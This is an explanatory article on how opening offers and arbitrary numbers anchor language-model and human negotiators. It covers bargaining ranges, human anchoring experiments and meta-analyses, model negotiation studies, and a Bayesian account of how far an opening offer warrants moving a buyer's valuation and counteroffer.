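# How opening offers and arbitrary numbers sway language-model negotiators

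## Background: opening offers, limits and anchors

Anchoring is the tendency to make judgments close to whatever number one saw first. Psychologists described it in people in the 1970s. It can cost money in bargaining, where the first price named can become the anchor. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as Claude and ChatGPT, now do some bargaining for people and companies. A model in this role is an agent, and the person or organisation it bargains for is its principal. An agent that gives too much weight to the other side's first number gets its principal a worse deal.

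### The sale of a bicycle

Suppose a woman is selling a used bicycle. A repair shop has offered to buy it for $120, so she would turn down any private buyer who offers less. That $120 is her reservation price, or limit, the worst price at which she still prefers a deal to no deal. A man who wants the bicycle can buy an equally good one across town for $200, so his reservation price is $200. Any price between the two limits leaves both of them better off, and these prices form the bargaining range. The surplus is the total gain from a deal, his limit minus hers, or $80. The price they settle on only determines how they divide the surplus. At $150, she gains $30 and he gains $50. If his limit were $110, there would be no bargaining range, and the right outcome would be no sale.

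Each of them also has a target price, the price they hope to get. Say hers is $190 and his is $140. Missing a target is disappointing, but the deal can still be worthwhile. If the buyer pays $170, he is still $30 better off than if he had gone across town. Going past a reservation price leaves a negotiator worse off than walking away. Negotiators usually keep both numbers to themselves, so each side has to guess the other's limit.

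The seller asks $240. This is the opening offer, the first price either side proposes. The buyer makes a counteroffer of $140. She comes down to $210, a concession of $30, he goes up to $160, and they close at $180. Her opening offer was more than he would have paid, which is common because sellers expect to come down. Asking $600 would have been an extreme opening offer, one far outside the bargaining range.

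In a second version of the example, the seller opens at $280 and the sale closes at $195. The bicycle, the repair shop and the rival bicycle are the same, and the surplus is still $80, but $15 of it has moved from the buyer to the seller. Whether the buyer made a mistake depends on what he could reasonably learn from the higher opening offer.

Bargaining over price alone is the simplest case, but many real bargains cover more. In *When Agents Meet*, Venkit, Wu and colleagues (2026) had buyer and seller agents negotiate ten terms of a vehicle purchase, including the warranty, the trade-in and the delivery date. In such a bargain, the limit is a package of terms rather than a single figure, and an opening position on any term could act as an anchor.

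### What an anchor is

The standard demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, they spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 in front of the participant, who said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel and then moved up or down from that number to an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 among those whose wheel stopped at 65. The 55-point gap between the starting numbers thus produced a 20-point gap between the median estimates, a little over a third as large. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

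An anchor is a number that someone meets before making a judgment or an offer and that pulls the judgment or offer toward itself. The wheel supplied an arbitrary anchor, one that carries no information about the matter at hand. Some people may still take any number an experimenter shows them as a hint, and a few later experiments that drew the number with a die or a random-number button found no effect. An anchor can also come from a person's own partial calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of students five seconds to estimate the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 in the group that saw the numbers in descending order, starting with 8 × 7 × 6, and 512 in the group that saw them in ascending order. Both groups had apparently multiplied the first few terms and then adjusted upward too little, since the correct answer is 40,320.

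An opening offer differs from a number on a wheel because the person who makes it may know something relevant. The seller has ridden the bicycle for three years, and her $280 might mean that she has just replaced the gears or that another buyer is coming at noon. It might also be a bluff. A buyer who raises his estimate a little on hearing it could be reasoning well, whereas any shift caused by an arbitrary anchor is error. An observer who sees only that the final price rose with the opening offer cannot tell how much of the rise was error and how much was a sensible response to evidence.

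An anchor can move three things, and it can move one without moving the others. Suppose the buyer has an agent do the bargaining, and the agent has looked at similar listings and values the bicycle at $170.

- **What the agent thinks the item is worth.** After the seller asks $280, the agent's estimate drifts up to $190. If the principal never set a firm limit, the most it is willing to pay may drift up as well.
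- **What it offers next.** The estimate stays at $170, but the agent counters with $160 where it would otherwise have said $140, perhaps because it picks its counteroffers by looking at the gap between the two sides.
- **What it accepts.** The agent would have held out against $190 if the seller had opened at $200. After an opening of $300 the same $190 looks like a large discount, and it says yes.

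An agent could pass a test of the first kind, in which someone asks it what the bicycle is worth, and still overpay through the second or the third. A firm limit of $200 stops the agent from paying $210, but it allows any price from $120 to $200, so an anchor can still shift the whole $80 of surplus to the seller.

### How a language model bargains

A developer can set up a language model as a negotiator by writing a prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. The prompt gives the model a role (buying a bicycle for a client), a limit (paying no more than $200) and a goal (paying as little as possible), often with some facts about the item. The two sides then take turns. At each turn, the software typically feeds the model the prompt and every message so far, and the model writes the next message, which may contain an offer, an acceptance or a refusal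 to continue. The exchange ends when one side accepts or walks away, or after a maximum number of rounds. With this arrangement, the opening offer remains in the text that the model processes at every later turn, whereas a person's memory of it might fade.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew the state of demand and the seller did not, and the two had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The prompts gave the formulas for each side's profit and the probabilities involved, but left the choice of offers to the models. Each party's limit was the point at which its profit reached zero, and nothing outside the model enforced it. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6%, and the strongest never. A limit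 that exists only in a prompt therefore depends on the model to follow it, which strong models did very reliably in this fairly simple setting.

Other details in the prompt can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Liang and Xu told each agent how much value a deal would lose with every round of delay, and these stated levels of patience accounted for 90% of the variation their design produced in how the surplus was split. Bargaining theory predicts an advantage for the more patient side, and here both sides knew the figures. When the agents could exchange only numbers, the buyer's share of the surplus rose from 41.9% to 51.3% for GPT-5-mini, one of the smaller OpenAI models. When Venkit and colleagues told seller agents what the buyer cared about most, the sellers did worse, and failed deals rose from 13% to 22%.

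Many experiments use self-play, in which the same model plays both sides. It is cheap and needs no second model, but the results are easy to misread. In self-play, Liang and Xu found that buyers took on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The 70% might mean that Qwen buys well or that it sells badly, and self-play can't separate the two because the buyer's gain is the same model's loss. When the strongest models of different companies were paired, Qwen kept only 27% as a seller, which suggests that it sells badly. Self-play may also fail to show how a model responds to extreme anchors, because a model that tends to open with modest prices will rarely face an extreme one from its own copy.

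### Where agents already bargain for principals

The most established use is procurement, where companies buy from their suppliers. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and around a fifth of them had signed standard terms that often nobody had negotiated, because hiring more human buyers to do it would have cost more than it brought in. Walmart turned to a chatbot that negotiates with the suppliers' human staff. The system now negotiates replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, according to MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, whereas at the shipping company Maersk a human expert approves the final agreement. An anchored agent is more dangerous without that approval, because nobody checks the price before it becomes binding.

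Pactum, whose agents Walmart uses, reports more than 50 large corporate customers with $55 billion of spending under management, and says that one of them, Honeywell, has run over 2,500 autonomous negotiations. Vertice (2026) launched an agent for buying software in September and says it has handled more than 4,000 negotiations covering $500 million of spending. These sellers' figures about their own products show that the practice is widespread, but the volume of spending doesn't measure how well the agents bargain.

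Consumer versions are newer and less polished. Meta's Muse can act for sellers on Facebook Marketplace. *Meta AI Shares Seller’s Address* (Kinchlow, 2026) reports that Muse arranged a sale for the technology reviewer Matt Robb and gave out his pickup address. The buyer then turned up at his home unexpectedly. In China, an agent called FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu (Liang and Xu).

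The most fully documented case is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment with real goods. In a short interview, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices and in what style. Their answers went into prompts for their agents, which then traded on the office's messaging system. Each person had $100 to spend, and the agents made deals without human sign-off. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

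One of the items was a used folding bicycle in need of repair. In an all-Opus run, the seller's agent opened at $75, the buyer's agent countered with $55, and they closed at $65 after the seller's agent proposed splitting the difference. If the opening had been $95 and everything else had stayed the same, splitting the difference would have given $75. When Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer, it got $38. Opus also got more for a lab-grown ruby. It asked $60 and sold the ruby for $65 after several buyers bid against each other, while Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35.

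The opening offers may not explain these gaps, because the two models may differ in many other ways and rival bidders helped push up the price of the ruby. A broader pattern in the data is more suggestive. Sellers who had told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that was explained by the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews, which were about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic took the asking prices into account, the aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect. The higher asking prices may have raised the sale prices, or these sellers may simply have owned better things. We can't tell which from this data, because nobody randomly varied the asking price for the same item.

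Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, had agents trade books on behalf of employees in six offices. It again found that the choice of model affected the outcome more than the instructions did.

Most people in the first experiment could not tell how well their agents had bargained. Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet on a seven-point fairness scale, where 4 was even, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. A principal whose agent follows the other side's first number probably won't notice from the deals, and will have to test the agent to find out.

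## What experiments on people show about first offers

Psychologists have studied first offers in human negotiations since the 1960s, and researchers who test language models often borrow their designs. The evidence from people is more mixed than its reputation suggests. Prices that might carry information, such as a seller's asking price, influence people fairly reliably. Arbitrary numbers have weaker and less consistent effects, and a very ambitious first offer can end the talks.

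### Estate agents and listing prices

Northcraft and Neale (1987) ran the best-known experiment on professionals, which *Anchoring and Adjustment* (Plous, 1993) describes in detail. Dozens of estate agents each spent twenty minutes touring one of two houses for sale in Tucson, Arizona. They received a ten-page packet with a description of the house, the asking prices of neighbouring houses and recent sale prices nearby. Packets for the same house differed only in its listing price. The more expensive house was listed at prices from $119,900 to $149,900. Its official appraisal, which the agents did not see, was $135,000.

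Agents who saw the lowest listing price valued that house at $114,204 on average, and agents who saw the highest valued it at $128,754. A $30,000 difference in listing price moved the average valuation by $14,550, or 49% of that difference. Psychologists call this ratio the anchoring index. It is 0% when the number has no effect and 100% when estimates move one for one with it. The listing price also shifted the lowest offer the agents said they would accept if they were selling, with an index of 42%.

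Most of the rise in the average valuation came between the two lowest listing prices, and the average fell slightly between $129,900 and $139,900. The index ranges from below zero to more than 100%, depending on which neighbouring pair of prices is used. A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an index of 67% for estate agents and 86% for students.

Only one in ten of the Tucson agents named the listing price among the three things that had mattered most. Some may have been unwilling to admit its influence, but Plous thinks many didn't notice it. Part of the shift may have been reasonable, since the agents couldn't have known that the experimenters had made up the listing prices.

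### First offers in live and scripted bargaining

In *First offers as anchors*, Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001) ran three experiments in which people bargained face to face or by email. The side that made the first offer got the better price. In one experiment, the sale of a factory, the average price was $19.7 million when the buyer made the first offer and $24.8 million when the seller did, according to Outlook Business' *Focusing on the small things*.

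Some of the people who received the first offer were told to focus on something that pointed away from it: the opponent's alternatives, the opponent's reservation price or their own target. In those groups, the advantage of going first disappeared. This is encouraging, but the groups were tiny. Orr and Guthrie (2006), in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, list samples of 16 to 20, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.40 between first offer and final price. With so few people, those correlations are not statistically distinguishable from zero, but they do little to show that the first offer had stopped affecting the price.

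Live negotiations are also hard to interpret because someone who opens ambitiously may concede slowly too, and that toughness could explain the good price instead of the first number. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025), in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, avoided this problem by using a scripted seller. They asked 1,052 people to buy a pharmaceutical plant for at most $25 million. The seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million and rejected anything lower, while the buyer could make up to four counteroffers. Higher openings drew higher counteroffers. The opening accounted for 13% of the variation in first counteroffers and 32% in final ones.

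The experiment's design accounts for part of the second figure. A buyer who faced the $21 million opening could close the deal at that price and had no reason to offer more, whereas a buyer who faced $36 million could raise their offers to the $25 million limit without closing. The first counteroffer is therefore a better measure of the opening's effect. In a companion experiment, 1,069 people negotiated several terms in the purchase of a café, and the opening had a weaker effect on their offers.

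An opening offer can also change what people accept. Orr and Guthrie describe an experiment by Korobkin and Guthrie (1994), in which students imagined a dispute over a defective car and considered a final settlement offer of $12,000. The seller had first offered some of them $2,000 and others $10,000. Those first offered $2,000 were more likely to settle, apparently because $12,000 looked generous by comparison.

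### The average effect across studies

Orr and Guthrie pooled 19 results from 16 articles and found an average correlation of 0.497 between the first number and the outcome, which implies that first numbers accounted for about a quarter of the variation in outcomes. They also take the correlation to mean that every extra dollar in the opening offer adds roughly fifty cents to the final price. That doesn't follow, because a correlation measures how closely two quantities move together. Prices could correlate perfectly with opening offers and still rise by only ten cents per dollar.

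Some of those first numbers were also real information. In one of the pooled studies, buyers of a used truck received a tip that the seller could get $15,000, $17,500 or $20,000 from someone else.

The correlation was 0.54 when negotiators had no other price to use as a guide and 0.38 when they knew something about the opponent's position, though the margins of error overlap. Orr and Guthrie also report a lower correlation of 0.37 for experienced negotiators. This number is doubtful because their table lists only two studies of experts, and both found higher correlations (0.39 and 0.78).

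Petrowsky and colleagues' meta-analysis is much larger, with 374 effects from 90 studies and 16,334 participants, and the only anchors it covers are first offers. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the number of standard deviations (the typical spread within a group) between two groups' averages. Journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, which inflates average effects, so the team applied seven methods for detecting or correcting this bias. The last column below gives corrected estimates where a method produced them.

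| Effect | Studies | Average g | Corrected g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better price from going first | 28 | 0.42 | −0.13 to 0.32 |
| Better price from an ambitious first offer than from a moderate one | 38 | 1.14 | 0.32 to 0.56 |
| Better price with larger first offers (correlational) | 34 | 1.56 | 0.82 to 1.44 |
| Fewer deals after an ambitious first offer | 7 | −0.42 | no bias found |
| Lower satisfaction for the other side | 15 | −0.40 | −0.34 |

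Going first may give almost no advantage by itself. The size of the first offer matters more, but the estimate that holds up best after correction is correlational. It is also the most vulnerable to confounding, because tough negotiators may both open high and bargain harder afterwards. Effects were smaller when the parties had several issues to settle, and nearly all the studies used written scenarios, laboratories or classrooms.

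In *Understanding the first-offer conundrum*, Schweinsberg, Petrowsky and colleagues (2023) analysed field data from 26 million eBay negotiations, in which the seller first lists a price and the buyer replies with an offer. Sale prices were closer to the buyer's offer than to the list price. The prices were not assigned at random, and eBay buyers may treat list prices as an invitation to haggle, but the result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that the first number has the most influence.

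### Two explanations

According to the insufficient-adjustment account, people start from the number they have heard and move away from it only until they reach a plausible one. Suppose a buyer thinks any reply between $130 and $180 would be sensible for a bicycle. He would work down to $180 after an opening of $280 and up to $130 after an opening of $90.

According to the other account, selective accessibility, the number changes what comes to mind. A buyer considering whether a house might be worth $750,000 thinks of features that would justify the price, such as the garden and the oak floors. He still recalls these easily when he forms his own estimate, so he judges the house on one-sided evidence. Galinsky describes the reverse case in HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, where a low price led mechanics to focus on a car's worn belts and failing clutch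 and neglect its low mileage.

An experiment by Strack and Mussweiler (1997) favours this second account. They asked people whether the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin was taller or shorter than 150 metres, then had some estimate its height and others its width. The number moved the height estimates much more, whereas a bare number in memory should have affected both equally. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people move in a single direction away from an anchor, which counts against the adjustment account.

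When Petrowsky and colleagues asked their buyers about these processes directly, the answers ran opposite to both theories. People who faced higher openings said they had thought less about the plant's benefits and were less reluctant to move away from the seller's number. People may not be able to observe these processes in themselves, or anger at a $36 million opening may have kept buyers from thinking about the plant's benefits. Higher openings also made the seller seem more powerful, and that impression helped explain the higher counteroffers.

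The same opening price can also have different effects depending on how the offer's wording affects the recipient's motivation. *Open to offers, but resisting requests* (Majer, Trötschel and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that varied whether the opening proposal stressed what the recipient would get or what the recipient would give up. The usual first-mover advantage appeared when the proposal stressed what the recipient would get, but it vanished or even reversed when the proposal stressed what they would give up, because recipients became less willing to concede.

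### When an extreme offer backfires

An extreme opening offer can raise the price, but it can also end the negotiation. In two experiments by Schweinsberg, Ku and colleagues (2012, *Starting high and ending with nothing*), such offers offended the people who received them and caused some to walk away. Negotiators with little power and those with a lot were equally offended, but it was the less powerful who left. In Petrowsky and colleagues' experiments, anger was the main link between high opening offers and buyers' expectation that talks would fail.

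Maaravi, Pazy and Ganzach (2014), in *Winning a battle but losing the war*, found that an aggressive first offer raised the profit on a single deal but lowered total profit over repeated deals in a market, where failed and drawn-out negotiations used up time. Schweinsberg (2026), in *The start of the deal*, reports that the best opening offer for a buyer on eBay averaged about 80% of the list price. The figure ranged from 33% to 95% depending on the product, the demand for it and how much the buyer wanted to be sure of a deal.

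Leaving failed negotiations out of the results can also make anchoring look stronger than it is. Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* reports an objection from Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School that earlier studies sometimes did this. Suppose ten buyers hear an outrageous price, and the five who would have paid least walk out. The average price among the remaining five will be high even if the offer changed nobody's mind. Bazerman adds that study volunteers may be keener to reach agreement than people bargaining with their own money, which would make extreme offers look safer than they are.

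### Arbitrary prices and what people will pay

In these cases the number came from someone with a stake in the deal or from a document that looked official. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested numbers with no connection to the goods. They asked 55 students to turn the last two digits of their social security numbers into a price, say whether they would buy each of six products at that price, and then state the most they would pay. The products included wine, chocolates and computer accessories, and the students' answers could lead to real purchases. Students with digits above the median were willing to pay roughly 60% to over 100% more than those below it, depending on the product. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest digits would pay $56 on average, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest.

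In another of their experiments, people said how much they would have to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered doing it for 50 cents asked for about 60 cents, and those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. The finding worried economists because it suggested that people have no stable idea of what an experience like this is worth to them.

Maniadis, Tufano and List (*One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, 2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. They also showed mathematically why a surprising first result has a fair chance of being false until other teams have reproduced it. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (*Anchoring in Economics*, 2020) pooled 53 studies of what people would pay or accept and found a moderate overall effect, smaller than early studies had reported.

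Anchoring in general holds up under this scrutiny. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, collected 2,601 effects from all kinds of judgment and found a large average difference between high and low anchors (g = 0.825), which remained large after they corrected for publication bias. But the effect was smaller or absent when the number was random, so the wheel-of-fortune experiment is a poor guide to how strongly random numbers usually sway people. Many people would also ignore random digits, so a model's ignoring them doesn't show how it would respond to a seller's asking price.

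### Warnings and other protection

Telling people about anchoring does little to protect them. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) had people consider a number before estimating how many physicians the local phone book listed. They warned some people that the number would contaminate their answers and told them to try to correct for it. Those people still gave higher estimates than people who had seen no number. Thorsteinson (2021), in *Knowledge of precise offers as a negotiating tactic*, found a similar result for precise first offers. People counter closer to a precise offer such as $4,983 than to a round $5,000, and knowing about the tactic did not weaken the effect.

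A legal duty to ignore a number doesn't help much either. In a study that Orr and Guthrie describe, trial judges decided the damages in a hypothetical car accident case. Some read that the plaintiff's lawyer had demanded $10 million at a settlement conference, which the rules of evidence required them to ignore. Those judges awarded $2.21 million on average, while judges who had read only that the plaintiff wanted a lot of money awarded $808,000. The medians were closer, at $1 million and $700,000, so a few very large awards account for much of the gap in the averages.

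People tend to be less swayed by a number when they have a specific reason to doubt it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked car mechanics and dealers to value a used car after hearing a high or low price for it, and the price had less influence on those who first had to argue against it. This technique, called considering the opposite, fits the selective-accessibility account because it brings neglected evidence to mind. Galinsky and Mussweiler's instruction to think about the opponent's alternatives may work in a similar way. Orr and Guthrie expect more benefit from consulting outside sources, such as prices from comparable deals or an expert.

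Evidence is mixed on whether financial incentives for accuracy weaken anchoring. Anchoring was weaker with such incentives in the studies Schley and Weingarten pooled, but not in their own preregistered study of 1,968 people, reported in *50 Years of Anchoring*. Knowledge of the subject and techniques for countering the bias reduced anchoring in both the pooled studies and the preregistered one.

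### What a fair comparison with models requires

Comparing a language model's negotiation result with a published human figure is usually uninformative because the conditions differ. The Tucson agents had walked through the house, and many of the students had bargained in person, whereas a model gets a written brief. For a useful comparison, people and models need the same brief, limit, opening offers and scripted counterpart. The items should also be new, since the famous experiments appear in many textbooks and a model may have learned their results in training.

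Whether people or models seem more susceptible to opening offers can depend on the measure used. Suppose raising the opening by $10 million raises people's counteroffers by $2 million and a model's by $1 million. People differ a great deal, so the standard deviation of their counteroffers might be $4 million, while repeated runs of one model tend to be similar, so the model's might be only $0.5 million. Then g is 0.5 for the people and 2 for the model, which makes the model look four times as susceptible although its counteroffers moved half as far. The anchoring index better reflects how far each moved, at 20% for the people and 10% for the model, but a fair comparison still requires the same gap between openings for both. Petrowsky and colleagues found that widening the gap by one percentage point added about 0.045 to g, and the uneven Tucson averages show that the index can also depend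 on the prices chosen.

Comparisons between people and models have to count failed negotiations for both. People sometimes walk out because an offer insults them. If a model rarely does so, more of its negotiations with the most extreme opening offers will end in deals, and its average price will include cases that the human average leaves out.

A hundred runs of one model are more like one negotiator answering a hundred times than like a hundred negotiators, so they support conclusions about that model only. The choice of people also matters, because the human volunteers in most of these studies were students or online participants who knew little about factories or pharmaceutical plants. For a company deciding whether to let an agent buy its supplies, the relevant comparison is with a professional buyer who has the market data at hand.

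## How far an opening offer should move a negotiator

To judge whether a buyer was right to raise his offer after a high opening, we need to know the warranted response, which is the change in a negotiator's position that the information in the opening offer justifies. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, studied how language models revise their answers and judged each revision by the evidence available at the time, whether or not the new answer was correct. The same rule suits bargaining. A buyer who pays more because the seller shows him a receipt for new gears has reasoned well, even if the receipt turns out to be forged.

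The size of the warranted response depends on what the buyer already knows and on what the seller's number could tell him.

### Numbers that carry no information

A negotiator should not change its offer at all in response to a number that has nothing to do with the item. If an agent offers more for a bicycle because the listing's reference number is 280 rather than 180, it has made an error, and a tester can tell without knowing anything else about the sale. *Fooling with facts* (2019), a large online experiment on anchoring, credits Chapman and Johnson with the point that uninformative numbers give the strongest proof of bias, because nobody has a rational reason to follow them. The experiment itself did not meet this standard, because its hints had to include relevant facts to keep people using the app. Some of the large effect it found may therefore have been a reasonable response to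 those facts.

The agent also needs a way to know that the number is arbitrary. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) varied how prompts described the number's source. Each question had a known numerical answer, and the prompt included that answer multiplied or divided by 1.5. Some prompts described the number as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, and others attributed the same number to a reliable reference source. Jhang calculated an anchoring index for each description, using logarithms so that equal proportional differences count equally.

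Suppose the true answer is 600, so the anchors are 900 and 400. If a model's estimates are 630 and 590 when the numbers are random, the index is ln(630/590) ÷ ln(900/400), or 8%. If its estimates are 800 and 450 when the numbers come from the reliable source, the index is 71%. Jhang calls the difference, here 63 percentage points, source selectivity. High selectivity shows that the model's estimates depend on where a number comes from. Low selectivity isn't always a fault, because it is reasonable for a model to disregard both anchors if it would answer 600 without them.

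Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that a number in the prompt swayed OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B far more when the model had no prior knowledge to draw on. Its median anchoring index was exactly 0% on general-knowledge questions and 90% to 101% on invented quantities, where it more or less repeated the number. Bose points out that this apparently extreme anchoring was arguably rational, because the number was the only information the model had. People, who often have some knowledge of the matter, have an index of around 49%. Unfortunately, Bose did not test the model on questions it could partly answer, which would be closer to a real negotiation, where a buyer usually has a rough idea of the right price.

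### When the buyer knows what the item is worth

If a buyer can get an equivalent bicycle across town for $200, the seller's bicycle is worth $200 to him. His valuation and his limit should stay the same whether she opens at $240, $280 or $600. An agent that raises its valuation to $220 in response to her offer has made an error, even if the seller is honest.

A high opening can reasonably change his beliefs about the seller's limit, though, and those beliefs affect his best counteroffer. Suppose he can make one final offer and thinks her limit is either $120 or $160. Offering $120 gains him $80 if her limit is $120 and nothing if it is $160. Offering $160 gains him $40 either way. If he puts the chance of the lower limit at 60%, he should offer $120, for an average gain of $48. If a high opening convinces him that the chance is only 40%, the average gain from offering $120 falls to $32,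 and he should offer $160. His offer rises by $40 even though the bicycle is worth no more to him than before.

It is less clear whether the opening offer should convince the buyer. Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that have no direct effect on anyone's payoff. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe a job applicant who wants the better-paid, more demanding post whatever her ability. The employer learns nothing from her claim to be highly able, because she would make it either way. A seller likewise wants the buyer to think her limit is high, whatever it really is, so the buyer should give little weight to "I couldn't go below $180" by itself.

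An asking price can be more informative than a bare claim, because a seller who asks too much may lose the sale. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, found evidence of this in millions of online negotiations. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8–12% lower, but they were 15–25% more likely to sell, and their sellers were more willing to accept a similar offer. A round price seems to come from a seller who would accept less money for a better chance of selling, so a buyer is right to respond with a lower offer. Earlier researchers had attributed the lower offers to bias, according to Backus and Tadelis (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*. People also tend to counter closer to an asking price of $4,983 than to one of $5,000, which may be partly sensible for the same reason.

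### When the price may reveal quality

Suppose an agent is buying a used delivery van for a company. From similar listings, it estimates that the van is worth $10,000, with a standard deviation of $1,000, so there is about a two-in-three chance that the true value is within $1,000 of the estimate. The seller, who has driven the van for years, asks $12,000. Assume for now that this is her honest estimate of the van's worth, but a rough one with a standard deviation of $3,000, because she knows the van better than she knows the market.

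The best combined estimate is a weighted average. Each number counts in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. *Posterior mean* (2026), a short explanation of the statistics, gives the formula, which in this case reads:

estimate = (prior estimate × its precision + price × its precision) ÷ (sum of the two precisions)

The standard deviation of the price is three times that of the agent's prior estimate, so the prior estimate is nine times as precise. The price therefore gets a weight of 1 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.1:

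0.9 × $10,000 + 0.1 × $12,000 = $10,200

The opening offer justifies raising the valuation by $200. If the agent raises it to $11,000 instead, the other $800 is error.

A buyer who knew less should move further. If the agent's own estimate had a standard deviation of $3,000, that estimate and the asking price would deserve equal weight, and the correct answer would be $11,000. If a mechanic's inspection cut the standard deviation to $300, the same asking price should move the estimate by only about $20. New information can also deserve more weight than old. The textbook chapter *Single Parameter Inference* gives the example of a man whose IQ is first estimated at 100, with a standard deviation of 15, and who then scores 120 on a test with a standard deviation of 10. The best estimate of his IQ becomes 113.8, more than two-thirds of the way from the first estimate to the test score.

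*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists and computer advice, reports that giving advice a weight of about 50% is generally rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. A seller's price often meets neither condition. She profits if the buyer overestimates the van's value, and she may have set her price from the same listings the agent saw, in which case it adds no new information. The Tucson estate agents therefore probably gave the listing price too much weight, since the shift in their valuations was justified only if that price was nearly as informative as everything else they had seen.

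The formula assumes errors follow a bell curve, and it gives implausible answers for extreme openings. If the seller asked $50,000, the formula would raise the estimate to $14,000. A sensible buyer would decide the seller was bluffing or had mistyped, and would barely change the estimate.

### Why an inflated price deserves less weight

Sellers usually ask for more than they think an item is worth. If every van seller added exactly $2,000, the agent could subtract it, treat the $12,000 as $10,000 and keep its estimate unchanged. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) presents a mathematical model with a similar result, in which a biased speaker exaggerates, sophisticated listeners infer the truth, and credulous listeners end up with inflated beliefs. Subtracting a fixed markup lowers the agent's estimate but leaves the weight on the asking price at 0.1,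 so each extra $1,000 still adds $100.

The weight itself should fall because sellers inflate by different amounts. Suppose the markup averages $2,000 with a standard deviation of $4,000, so that some sellers underprice for a quick sale and others add $6,000 or more. The agent can't tell whether a high price reflects a good van or a large markup. If the markup has nothing to do with the van's quality, the two sources of error combine into a standard deviation of $5,000 (the square root of 3,000² + 4,000²). The weight drops to 1/26, a little under 0.04, so each extra $1,000 in the asking price should raise the agent's estimate by only about $38.

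Sellers may also learn how buyers respond. Farrell and Rabin observe that if a listener discounts every claim by a fixed amount, the speaker can exaggerate by that much more. They add that vague claims can stay credible when exact ones can't, provided the speaker has only a limited incentive to exaggerate. For example, a seller might say "$11,900" when she means $11,400, but if she could say only "runs well" or "needs work", she might tell the truth for fear that a large exaggeration would drive the buyer away.

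In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) model a decision-maker who relies on numbers that other people can inflate. The more the decision depends on the number, the more people inflate it, and the number becomes less informative because some people are better at inflating it than others. In their illustration, a naive decision-maker who overlooks the inflation raises the decision by 1 for each unit of the number. One who keeps re-estimating the relationship as people adapt might settle at 0.7. The best policy would be to commit to a lower figure, say 0.6, even though the resulting data would appear to justify 0.75.

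A company that buys from thousands of suppliers has a reason to underreact to asking prices, because suppliers can learn how its agent responds to them. A man buying one bicycle doesn't have that reason, because the seller names her price before she knows anything about his habits.

### Toughness and susceptibility as a line

A straight line gives a simple description of how an agent responds to openings:

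counteroffer = a + b × opening offer

The slope, b, is how many dollars the counteroffer rises for each extra dollar in the opening offer. The warranted slope, b*, is how many dollars it should rise given the information in the opening offer. The agent's susceptibility is the excess, b − b*. If b is 0.25 and b* is 0.05, the counteroffer rises 20 cents more per extra dollar than the information justifies.

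The same kind of line can describe the agent's valuation or the final price, but b* may differ. For the bicycle, b* is zero for the valuation but may be above zero for the counteroffer. For the van with the honest seller, b* is 0.1 for the valuation. If the agent's policy is to offer 80% of its valuation, b* for the counteroffer is 0.08.

A tougher buyer has a lower line, meaning that it makes lower offers on average, whatever the opening. The four buyers below each have a limit of $100 and face openings of $120 and $200. We assume that the openings carry no information, so b* is zero.

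| Buyer | Offer after $120 | Offer after $200 | Average offer | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough and resistant | $50 | $50 | $50 | 0 | $50 |
| Tough and susceptible | $40 | $60 | $50 | 0.25 | $10 |
| Soft and resistant | $80 | $80 | $80 | 0 | $80 |
| Soft and susceptible | $70 | $90 | $80 | 0.25 | $40 |

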